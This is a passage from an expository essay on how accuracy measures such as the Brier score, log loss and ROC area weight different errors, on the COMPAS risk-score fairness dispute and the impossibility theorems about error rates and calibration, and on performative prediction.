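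The Brier score's weights are easy to find for an event that does not occur. Users with thresholds above q did not act, so they lose nothing. Users with thresholds at or below q acted needlessly, and each loses c. If all thresholds count equally, with a weight of 1, the average loss is

∫₀^q c dc = q²/2

The Brier penalty is q², which is exactly twice as much, so its weight is 2 at every threshold. For a prediction of 30%, the average loss is 0.045 and the Brier penalty is 0.09. The same calculation for an event that does occur gives (1 − q)²/2, again half the penalty. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they state this result, but their proof contains it. It never affects which model has the better score.)

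Log loss has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). For an event that does not occur, the c in the loss cancels the c in the weight:

∫₀^q c/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫₀^q 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − q)

This is the log loss for that event. Its weights are much larger at the ends of the scale than in the middle:

| Threshold | Weight in the Brier score | Weight in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 1,001 |
| 1% | 2 | 101 |
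| 10% | 2 | 11 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 |

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally only in units where the two losses add up to 1, so its weighting is not neutral. In the units of net benefit, where finding a true case is always worth 1, the Brier score gives a threshold c a weight of 2(1 − c), so a threshold of 10% counts nine times as much as one of 90%. Flores and colleagues defend the Brier score's units for averaging over patients who agree on how bad the disease is but disagree about the side effects of treatment. This assumption about what people value is sensible for cancer screening.

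### Two models and two winners

Suppose half the patients in a group have a true risk of 2% and the other half have a true risk of 50%. Model A predicts 0.1% for the low-risk half and 50% for the high-risk half. Model B predicts 2% and 60%. Each model is right about only one half of the group.

The table compares the models on four measures. The last two are excess losses, which are how much worse a model does on average than one that reports the true probabilities. If the true probability is p and the model reports q, the excess squared error is (q − p)², and the excess log loss is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

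| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a 50% threshold | 74% | 74% | Tie |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.81 | 0.81 | Tie |
| Excess squared error | 0.0002 | 0.005 | A |
| Excess log loss | 0.021 | 0.010 | B |

Model A's mistake affects only users with thresholds between 0.1% and 2%. For example, a doctor might prescribe a cheap, safe drug to anyone with at least a 1% risk. If she relies on model A, she will leave 500 of every 1,000 patients untreated, and 10 of them will fall ill. At a 1% threshold, a missed case is as bad as 99 false alarms, so the 10 missed cases are as bad as 990 false alarms. She avoids only 490 false alarms in exchange, so she should use model B.

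Model B's mistake affects only users with thresholds between 50% and 60%. A surgeon who operates when the predicted risk is at least 55% should use model A, because with model B she would operate on 500 patients whose true risk is only 50%. A user whose threshold is between 2% and 50% would make the same decisions with either model. Which model counts as more accurate depends on how much weight someone gives to the doctor's decisions and to the surgeon's.

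Two measures of accuracy can also rank real forecasts differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But Trinity's log loss was 0.587, while the Korean agency's was infinite because at least one of its forecasts had given a probability of 0% or 100% and been wrong.

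The economist Reinhard Selten rejected the logarithmic rule because it treats a mistaken probability of zero as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgement he called unacceptable in a passage quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues. His objection is less convincing where small probabilities matter. As Levinstein notes, a homeowner who thinks the chance of a fire is 1% will pay far more for insurance than one who thinks it is 0.01%. But he adds that one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same decision, so the logarithmic rule does not fit the homeowner's needs perfectly either.

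### What the area under the ROC curve weighs

The ROC curve plots the share of true cases a model finds against its false positive rate at each threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An area of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area depends only on the order of the scores, so models A and B have the same area.

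The area looks objective, because nobody has to choose a threshold or a cost ratio to calculate it. Hand showed that it nonetheless amounts to an average of losses over thresholds, if users act at the best threshold for their costs. The weights come from the model's own scores. For a calibrated model with base rate π,

ROC area = 1 − (average loss at thresholds drawn from the model's own predictions) / (2π(1 − π))

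In the example, a calibrated model would give half the patients 2% and half 50%, so thresholds of 2% and 50% each get half the weight. The average loss per patient is 0.0148 at the first threshold and 0.13 at the second, so the weighted average is 0.0724. The base rate is 26%, so the area is 1 − 0.0724/0.3848, or 0.81. A threshold of 10% gets no weight. If a second model gave every patient 26%, its area would depend only on the losses at a threshold of 26%.

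Hand calls it nonsensical to weigh errors differently for different models, since missing a cancer is equally bad whichever model misses it. He compares it to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on how tall each person is. When two models have similar areas under the curve, those areas may still average over quite different decisions.

His objection is weaker when a program has a limited number of places. The number of people the program can admit is then what varies, and *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the area gives each possible number the same weight for every model. The area is therefore a reasonable way to compare scores for a care-management program whose managers do not yet know how many nurses they will have. It suits bail decisions less well, because a judge can release any number of defendants.

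Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every model. He recommended that researchers choose the weights from their knowledge of the problem, and offered a default for those who can't. He rejected equal weights because few real problems make extreme cost ratios as likely as moderate ones. His default weight is proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the decision threshold, and he admitted that this choice is partly arbitrary. It is the reciprocal of the weight in log loss. Hand's default therefore gives a 50% threshold about 25 times the weight of a 1% threshold, while log loss does the reverse.

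### The measures researchers use

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, using a language model to identify the measures in each. Among papers with two-way classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at the International Conference on Machine Learning and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. At CHIL, a conference on health, 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve and 33.6% reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. Flores and colleagues checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a few misread papers could not explain the gap. Accuracy was most common at FAccT, the conference devoted to fairness, even though it counts a wrongful detention and a wrongful release as equally bad.

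Engineers often train models with log loss and then choose between the finished models by accuracy, which weighs errors differently.

The choice of measure can change which model a clinic would use. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk. Two used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, one with data on breast density and one without. The other two used XGBoost, a popular machine learning method, and the researchers trained one of these to focus on a threshold of 2%. Experts disagree about the level of risk at which to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, but their proposed thresholds lie between 1.66% and 3%. The researchers therefore also calculated log loss over that range alone, by raising every lower prediction to 1.66% and reducing every higher one to 3% before scoring.

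| | Logistic, without density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, adjusted to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area (higher is better) | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Log loss, all thresholds (lower is better) | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% (lower is better) | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

A different model scores best on each measure. The adjusted model has by far the worst log loss over all thresholds but the best over the range that matters for tamoxifen. A clinic could reasonably use it to decide on tamoxifen, but should not reuse its probabilities for a treatment that is given only when a patient's risk is at least 30%.

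### When the weights make no difference

Reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss at every threshold. A model that did this for every case would therefore have the lowest expected loss under every proper scoring rule, however the rule weighted different errors. The weights matter only because real models' probabilities are inaccurate, and engineers must decide which inaccuracies to accept.

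An imperfect model can also beat its rival under every proper rule if its losses are lower at every threshold. In the solar flare comparison, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts beat the Korean agency's in this way. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting each model's loss against the threshold, as a decision curve does with net benefit. If the curves do not cross, it is a matter of fact which model is better.

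Models are usually imperfect because they have limited data or too simple a form. Different proper rules can then lead to different fitted models and rankings, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shows with synthetic examples. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real events, rewarding them under five proper rules. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic rule had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. Overall accuracy differed less than calibration did, so for many uses the choice between proper rules may matter less than using one at all.

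### A weighting nobody chose

Most people who use these measures never think about how they weight different errors. Engineers train with squared error or log loss largely because the mathematics is convenient, and they report accuracy because it is familiar. If a value judgement requires someone to have judged how much each kind of error matters, a weighting adopted by default is not a value judgement.

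But Ward's distinction between what motivates a choice and what justifies it applies here too. A hospital that chooses a model by its log loss relies on a measure that weighs errors at a 1% threshold far more heavily than errors at 50%. Mathematical convenience may be a good reason to train a model with log loss, but it gives patients no reason to accept the hospital's choice. To defend that choice, the hospital must either defend the weights or show that other reasonable weights would have led to the same model. Defending the weights requires a value judgement, even if nobody made one when choosing the model.

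Only part of that defence concerns values. In Levinstein's account, the weight on a threshold is the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes of that decision. A hospital can estimate the probability by counting how often its doctors consider tamoxifen or surgery, but it can't learn from its records how bad a needless operation is compared with a late diagnosis. Philosophers disagree about whether some proper rule is the best measure of closeness to the truth regardless of the stakes, but a hospital choosing a model for its patients has to take the stakes into account.

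Some forecasters and engineers choose the weights on purpose. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2024), by Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, advises choosing a scoring rule according to the thresholds at which people act. Its example is a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes weights for scoring AI agents that estimate whether they will complete a task. One option puts more weight on low thresholds to increase the penalty for an agent that is confident and then fails, because false confidence can delay a handover to a human.

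A researcher comparing general methods may have no particular decision in mind. She can reasonably use a conventional weighting so that others can compare their results with hers, which is why Hand proposed one. A court that chose a method because it scored best would need a better reason for the weights, since the method's errors would harm defendants and victims.

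## Comparing error rates between groups

Even when a court chooses a sensible threshold and measure of accuracy, the model's mistakes can affect one group more than another. The best-known dispute about this is over COMPAS, the score at issue in the *Loomis* case. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that defendants with the same score had much the same risk, whatever their race. Both sides used the same records, and their figures were largely correct.

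### What ProPublica counted

COMPAS was made by Northpointe, which renamed itself equivant in 2017. Most people who enter jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software produces risk scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. None of the 137 questions is about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

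For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept those assigned before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, so they measured rearrest, a proxy for crime. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in those scores. The table gives their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

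| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| **False positive rate** | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people whom police did not rearrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people whom police did rearrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool made opposite mistakes about the two groups.

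Northpointe cited the last row. Police rearrested about 60% of flagged defendants of either race, so a judge could draw much the same conclusion from a flag whatever the defendant's race. The same holds for individual scores. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that, among defendants with a score of 7, police rearrested 60% of the white ones and 61% of the Black ones.

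Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rates by grouping medium scores with high ones. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica answered that the gap between Black and white defendants grew when it counted only high scores. Black defendants who were not rearrested were then three times as likely as white ones to have been flagged.

Another of ProPublica's answers was mistaken. The reporters calculated a likelihood ratio for each group, which is the share of rearrested people who were flagged divided by the share of other people who were flagged. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. They concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant, but their own table shows the reverse. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of rearrest. A flag raised the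 odds from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants. The proportional increase was larger for white defendants, but their odds were still lower after the increase because they had started lower.

ProPublica estimated that it had matched nearly 4% of people to the wrong records, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in how it built the two-year dataset. These errors make the exact percentages less certain than they look, but the conflict between the two standards does not depend on them because it follows from arithmetic.

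### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that connects the four rates in the table. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. In this group, pN people have the outcome, and the model flags all of them except the share it misses:

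true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

The other (1 − p)N people do not have the outcome, and the model flags some of them by mistake:

false positives = (1 − p)N × FPR

A share PPV of flagged people are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. The number of false positives is therefore the number of true positives multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV:

(1 − p)N × FPR = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

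Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates must then be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome in each group.

Suppose the base rates are 51% and 39%, roughly as in Broward County, and that in both groups the PPV is 60% and the FNR is 35%. If each group has 2,000 people, police rearrest 1,020 in the first group, and the model flags 663 of them. A PPV of 60% means two false positives for every three true positives, so the model also flags 442 of the 980 people whom police do not rearrest, or 45%. In the second group, it flags 507 of the 780 people rearrested and 338 of the 1,220 others, or 28%.

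A court that wants equal false positive rates therefore has to let another rate differ:

| What is equal | Base rate | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 51% | 60% | 35% | 45% |
| | 39% | 60% | 35% | 28% |
| FPR and FNR | 51% | 66% | 35% | 35% |
| | 39% | 54% | 35% | 35% |
| PPV and FPR | 51% | 60% | 60% | 28% |
| | 39% | 60% | 35% | 28% |

To get an equal rate in the last arrangement, a court would have to make the strange choice of using a much worse model for the first group, one that missed 60% of the people police later rearrested.

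### The same conflict for probabilities

Chouldechova's equation applies to flags made at a single threshold. A score can be calibrated in both groups and still have different predictive values at a given threshold. For example, one group's flagged members may have scores just above the threshold, while the other group's have scores far above it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

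- **Calibration within groups.** The scores are calibrated in each group taken separately.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. According to the theorem, a set of scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, so that everyone can have a correct score of 0 or 1.

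The reason takes only a few lines. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group equals the base rate:

py + (1 − p)x = p

Rearranging gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y), or

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, then so is the left-hand side, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction (x = 0 and y = 1), where the division is impossible. With base rates of 51% and 39%, if people who are not rearrested have an average score of 35% in both groups, then people who are rearrested must average 66% in the first group and 45% in the second.

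Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as a score always works in that case, but such scores are uninformative.

### The same score by sex

The Broward County records contain a second comparison that attracted much less attention. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, repeated ProPublica's analysis for men and women:

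| | Base rate | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 47.3% | 32.4% | 37.1% | 63.5% |
| **Women** | 35.7% | 32.1% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

The error rates for women and men are nearly equal, but the predictive values differ. At every score, police rearrested a smaller share of women than of men. Women had scores one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk. ProPublica noticed the difference and reported that Northpointe sold a separate version of the tool for women, which Broward County did not use.

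Downey calculated that giving flags the same meaning for both sexes would require a threshold of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rate would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the tool would miss 31% of the men and 74% of the women whom police rearrested.

COMPAS thus comes close to meeting Northpointe's standard across races and ProPublica's across sexes. Readers who think the tool is unfair to women, because a score of 6 should mean the same for everybody, are relying on the standard by which it treats Black and white defendants alike. If they think instead that it is unfair to Black defendants because of their higher false positive rate, they have to explain why the tool is fair to women, or show that race and sex call for different standards.

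### The case for equal error rates

It seems unfair for a Black defendant and a white defendant to have different chances of a harsher decision if neither would be rearrested after release, because neither will do anything to justify it. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. If everyone who is flagged gets a longer penalty, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their flag rates. If a flag added 100 days, then at ProPublica's rates, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve 21 more days on average than white defendants who would not be.

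This argument applies when a flag leads to something bad. Some agencies instead use scores to decide whom to help, and the group with more flags may then be better off. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and warns that a score can pass a statistical test and still do harm, depending on how people use it.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a more careful defence of comparing error rates. She argues that predictive value bears on what we should believe about a person, while fairness mostly concerns how we treat people, and that how we should treat someone does not always follow from what we should believe about them. In her example, a doctor recommends rabies injections for a baby who almost certainly does not have rabies, because the disease is fatal if untreated.

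Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, because how we treat people depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if the tool's designers thought missing a reoffender was the worse mistake for Black defendants, but wrongly flagging someone was worse for white defendants. A court would plainly be discriminating if it convicted Black defendants on the balance of probabilities but required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants.

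She then concedes that this appearance is misleading. The same standard of proof produces different ratios when the evidence against the groups differs. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair procedure would release nearly all of them. The same procedure would convict far more of a group arrested on strong evidence. Error rates depend on both the standard a court applies and the mix of cases it hears.

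Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. They should lead people to check whether arrest records exaggerate one group's offending. Even accurate records may perpetuate an earlier wrong. If Black children attended worse schools and left early, and leaving school early raises a risk score, a court that uses the score penalises them for having been treated badly. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice".

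One can object that the ratios add no evidence of their own, because when predictive values are about equal, the gap in error rates follows from the gap in base rates. Anyone worried about biased arrests could investigate the base rates directly. Hellman answers that the error rates show how the difference in base rates affects people, which makes possible bias in them more serious and justifies spending more on better data. That seems right, but it supports investigating the data more than adjusting the scores. Equal error rates are also easy to achieve in ways that help nobody, such as wrongly flagging more white defendants to close the gap in false positive rates.

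Her preferred remedy is to make the predictions more accurate. If the predictive value in the worked example rose to 90% in both groups and the false negative rate fell to 10%, the false positive rates would fall from 45% and 28% to 10% and 6%. One way to improve accuracy is to use race to decide which other facts should count, and she argues that the law allows this more than many designers assume. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. However, no one has come close to such accuracy in predicting rearrest, so this remedy can reduce the gap but not remove it.

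### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require equal error rates. He looks for a prediction method that is clearly fair and checks which statistical criteria it meets. Any criterion it fails cannot be necessary for fairness.

In his example, everyone receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. The method uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

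| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The error rates and predictive values differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden goes through eleven criteria from the literature and shows that the method violates all of them at once except calibration within groups. Yet nobody has wronged the people in room B. Their results are harder to predict because their coins' chances of landing heads are closer to 50%.

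Hedden also argues in favour of calibration. If a score of 30% meant a different probability for each group, anyone using the scores would have to interpret them differently depending on a person's group. He adds that calibration may not be enough for fairness, and that violating the other criteria can still be evidence that something is wrong.

People are in the rooms by chance, whereas race affects where people live, how police treat them and what their records contain. Hedden accepts this difference but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a response she wrote with Eleonora Viganò and other colleagues, in which they argue that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One relevant difference is that a coin's label gives the chance for that coin, while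 a defendant's score reflects how often police rearrested other people with similar records. This gives the defendant a reason to object to the comparison that nobody in room B has.

This reply weakens the analogy but does not show that equal error rates are a general requirement of fairness. It still needs an explanation of why relying on other people's records makes unequal error rates unfair in themselves, since the more natural complaint is about the records.

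Others doubt that fairness requires even calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we do not consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hellman makes a related point with an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on the direction of the errors, since some men may get better grades than they deserve. By this reasoning, the objection to using COMPAS on women is that it overstates their risk, which exposes them to harsher treatment. A score that understated their risk would be equally uncalibrated but would give women less reason to object.

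A dishonest official can also easily produce calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine one who wants to release every white defendant. Among both Black and white defendants, 20% reoffend. The official sorts Black defendants carefully into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, but if the court jails everyone who scores above 30%, it jails the riskiest Black defendants and no white ones. They compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their incomes so that it can turn down creditworthy people in poorer areas.

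Whether a risk score passes a calibration test can also depend on how long researchers track people. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tested whether risk scores account for racial differences in the time until people reoffend. In the low-risk group, a significant difference between races became detectable after about nine months. The same score can therefore correspond to similar reoffending rates across races over a short pretrial period but different rates over two years.

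### One threshold and its cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the debate compares the wrong quantities. A court that weighs preventing violent crime against how bad it considers detention to be should detain everyone whose risk is above a single threshold. They prove that a court which also requires equal false positive rates does best by setting a separate threshold for each race. It might jail white defendants whose risk is above 10% and Black defendants whose risk is above 20%, so it would jail a white defendant with a 15% risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk.

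When a court applies the same risk threshold to everyone, gaps in error rates between groups result from how risk is distributed within each group. The false positive rate can differ because it averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether a court is stricter with one group, they compare the least risky person it detains from each group. Hedden's coins illustrate the same problem, because the method uses a threshold of 50% in both rooms.

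The researchers used records of 3,377 defendants from ProPublica's data to estimate the harm from equalising the groups. They built their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, leaving out race, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. With a single risk threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table shows the results when the court also had to meet a fairness rule. "Low risk" describes detainees whom the court would have released under the single threshold.

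| Rule | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detain the same share of each race | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detain the same share of each race among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

These harms depend on the assumption that the court always detains 30% of defendants. Each time the court releases a riskier Black defendant under the rule, it has to jail a less risky white one. A court could instead wrongly detain fewer Black defendants without jailing anyone else in their place. That would also lead to more crime, but fewer people would be in jail. If jail is as bad as respondents to Stevenson and Mayson's survey judged, the court should detain far fewer than 30% anyway.

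*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes a different objection, citing work on less discriminatory alternatives which suggests that reducing false positives does not necessarily increase false negatives. This is compatible with the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, which takes the risk estimates as fixed. A court with the best possible estimates must give something up to equalize error rates, but courts rarely have estimates that good. The model built by Corbett-Davies and colleagues ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. A court with a mediocre tool may be able to reduce both kinds of error by replacing it.

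The most damaging objection to a single threshold is that the same probability of arrest can correspond to different probabilities of crime in different groups. If police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a third of those in another, a 20% chance of arrest corresponds to a 40% chance of offending in the first group and a 60% chance in the second. A court that used a 20% threshold for everyone would be stricter with the more heavily policed group, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated to arrests.

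Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, accept this and say that it has no easy solution. They mention that it is common to predict arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less affected by differences in policing. But the gap in error rates remains. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives false positive rates for COMPAS's violence score of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants.

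Violent offences are also rare, which lowers the predictive value for everyone. In the COMPAS data, 17.3% of people overall and 47% of those flagged were rearrested for a violent offence. According to a calculation in the same paper, if the base rate were 3%, which is more typical of the period before trial, 12% of those flagged would be.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a single threshold is not always best. A bank might reasonably set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because a diverse student body benefits every student. Their defence of a single threshold therefore depends on a judgement that, in bail decisions, the direct harms of crime and detention matter more than these wider effects.

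### What the theorem leaves open

Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, every method gives unequal results on at least one proposed measure of fairness. The designer of a score therefore chooses which inequality to accept, even if she has never heard of the theorem. The proof does not rank the measures, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that they do not mean to recommend one. Someone might prefer equal predictive values because they think people with the same score should be treated alike, or equal error rates because they think people who behave alike should be treated alike. Either preference requires a view about what courts owe to defendants.

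Hedden's coin example and Hellman's concession make it hard to hold that unequal error rates are always unfair. Calibration is a more plausible minimum standard than equal error rates, but only if the label is sound and the designers have used the information they had about everyone. A large gap in error rates is a good reason to check whether both conditions hold, though no one can tell from Broward County's arrest records whether the label is sound.

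The same arithmetic applies to human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, and Chouldechova's equation covers any yes-or-no decision. A judge who has never seen a risk score still jails some people who would have stayed out of trouble and releases some who will get into it. Her error rates will differ between groups whenever base rates differ and her predictive values are about equal. Her rates are harder to check than a model's because she does not record scores. Without risk scores, courts would therefore face the same choice with less information about how they were making it.

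Recent evaluations suggest that judges' own decisions often determine how a tool affects each group. New York City's Release Assessment estimates how likely people are to return to court and recommends that judges release them without bail, consider all options, or not release them on their own promise to return. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) examined how closely judges follow these recommendations. Shang's *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (2025) summarizes the report as finding that judges do not follow the recommendations and are not consistent across races.

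Shang also describes a Harvard Kennedy School report on a Massachusetts reform that involved no score. From 2017, judges setting bail there had to consider what a defendant could afford. The share of white people held before trial fell by 40%, while the share of Black people fell by 3.1%.

Randomised evidence suggests small effects on racial differences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the Public Safety Assessment did not significantly change judges' error rates, and that this held across race and gender. An earlier analysis of preliminary trial data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little effect on racial differences in judges' decisions, but the score appeared to widen an existing difference between men and women.

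Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a 2025 study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at picking out relevant details. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did little to predict misconduct. Better judgement of this kind would reduce both types of error, and so shrink the gaps between groups without adjusting thresholds by race.

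*Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* analysed more than 650,000 cases from 2004 to 2024 and found that the racial disparity in recommendations to detain fell by 75%. A significant and lasting drop followed the full adoption of a risk assessment tool in 2011, though other changes over those two decades may have contributed. The study measured how often officials recommended detention, not how often they were wrong. To tell whether the remaining disparity reflects a difference in risk or a stricter standard for Black defendants, researchers would need the risk of borderline defendants in each group and a record of offending that does not depend on whom the police chose to arrest.

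## When a prediction changes the outcome

Accuracy and error rates are calculated as if predictions had no effect on outcomes. That is reasonable for weather forecasts, which do not affect the weather. But hospitals and police forces act on predictions, and their actions help determine what happens. More than one prediction can then be correct, and the most accurate one can lead to the worst results.

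### Two correct predictions for the same patients

Suppose 100 patients have the same illness. Thirty would survive with treatment, and none would survive without it. The treatment has no serious side effects and nobody else needs it, so the hospital ought to treat them all. But it treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 40%.

| Model's prediction | Hospital's response | Survivors | Brier score (lower is better) |
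|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Treats nobody | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | Treats everyone | 30 | 0.25 |

The first model is off by 0.1 for every patient, so its Brier score, the average squared error, is 0.01. The second is off by 0.5 for every patient, whether they live or die, so its score is 0.25. A hospital that compared the models' accuracy after deployment would keep the first, even though the second saved 30 lives.

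Retraining would not help. If engineers retrained the second model on its own results, they would see that 30% of patients had survived and would lower the prediction to 30%. That is below the threshold, so the hospital would stop treating these patients and all of them would die. The next model would predict 0%, and no later data would contradict it.

Now suppose the threshold is 25%. A prediction of 0% leads to no treatment and no survivors, while a prediction of 30% leads to treatment and 30 survivors. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, so an engineer who wants only to describe what will happen has no reason to prefer either. The 0% prediction gets a better Brier score (0 versus 0.21, where lower is better) because certain deaths are easier to predict than uncertain survival.

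### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning a general framework for such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary training assumes the data come from a fixed source, but in their framework the data depend on the model in use. Let θ stand for a model's settings, Z for a case with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on that case. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people act on the predictions of model θ.

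A model θ\* is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces:

E[ℓ(Z; θ\*)] ≤ E[ℓ(Z; θ)] for every θ, with Z drawn from D(θ\*) on both sides

It is performatively optimal if its average loss is still the lowest when each rival faces the data that the rival itself would produce:

E[ℓ(Z; θ\*)] with Z from D(θ\*) ≤ E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z from D(θ), for every θ

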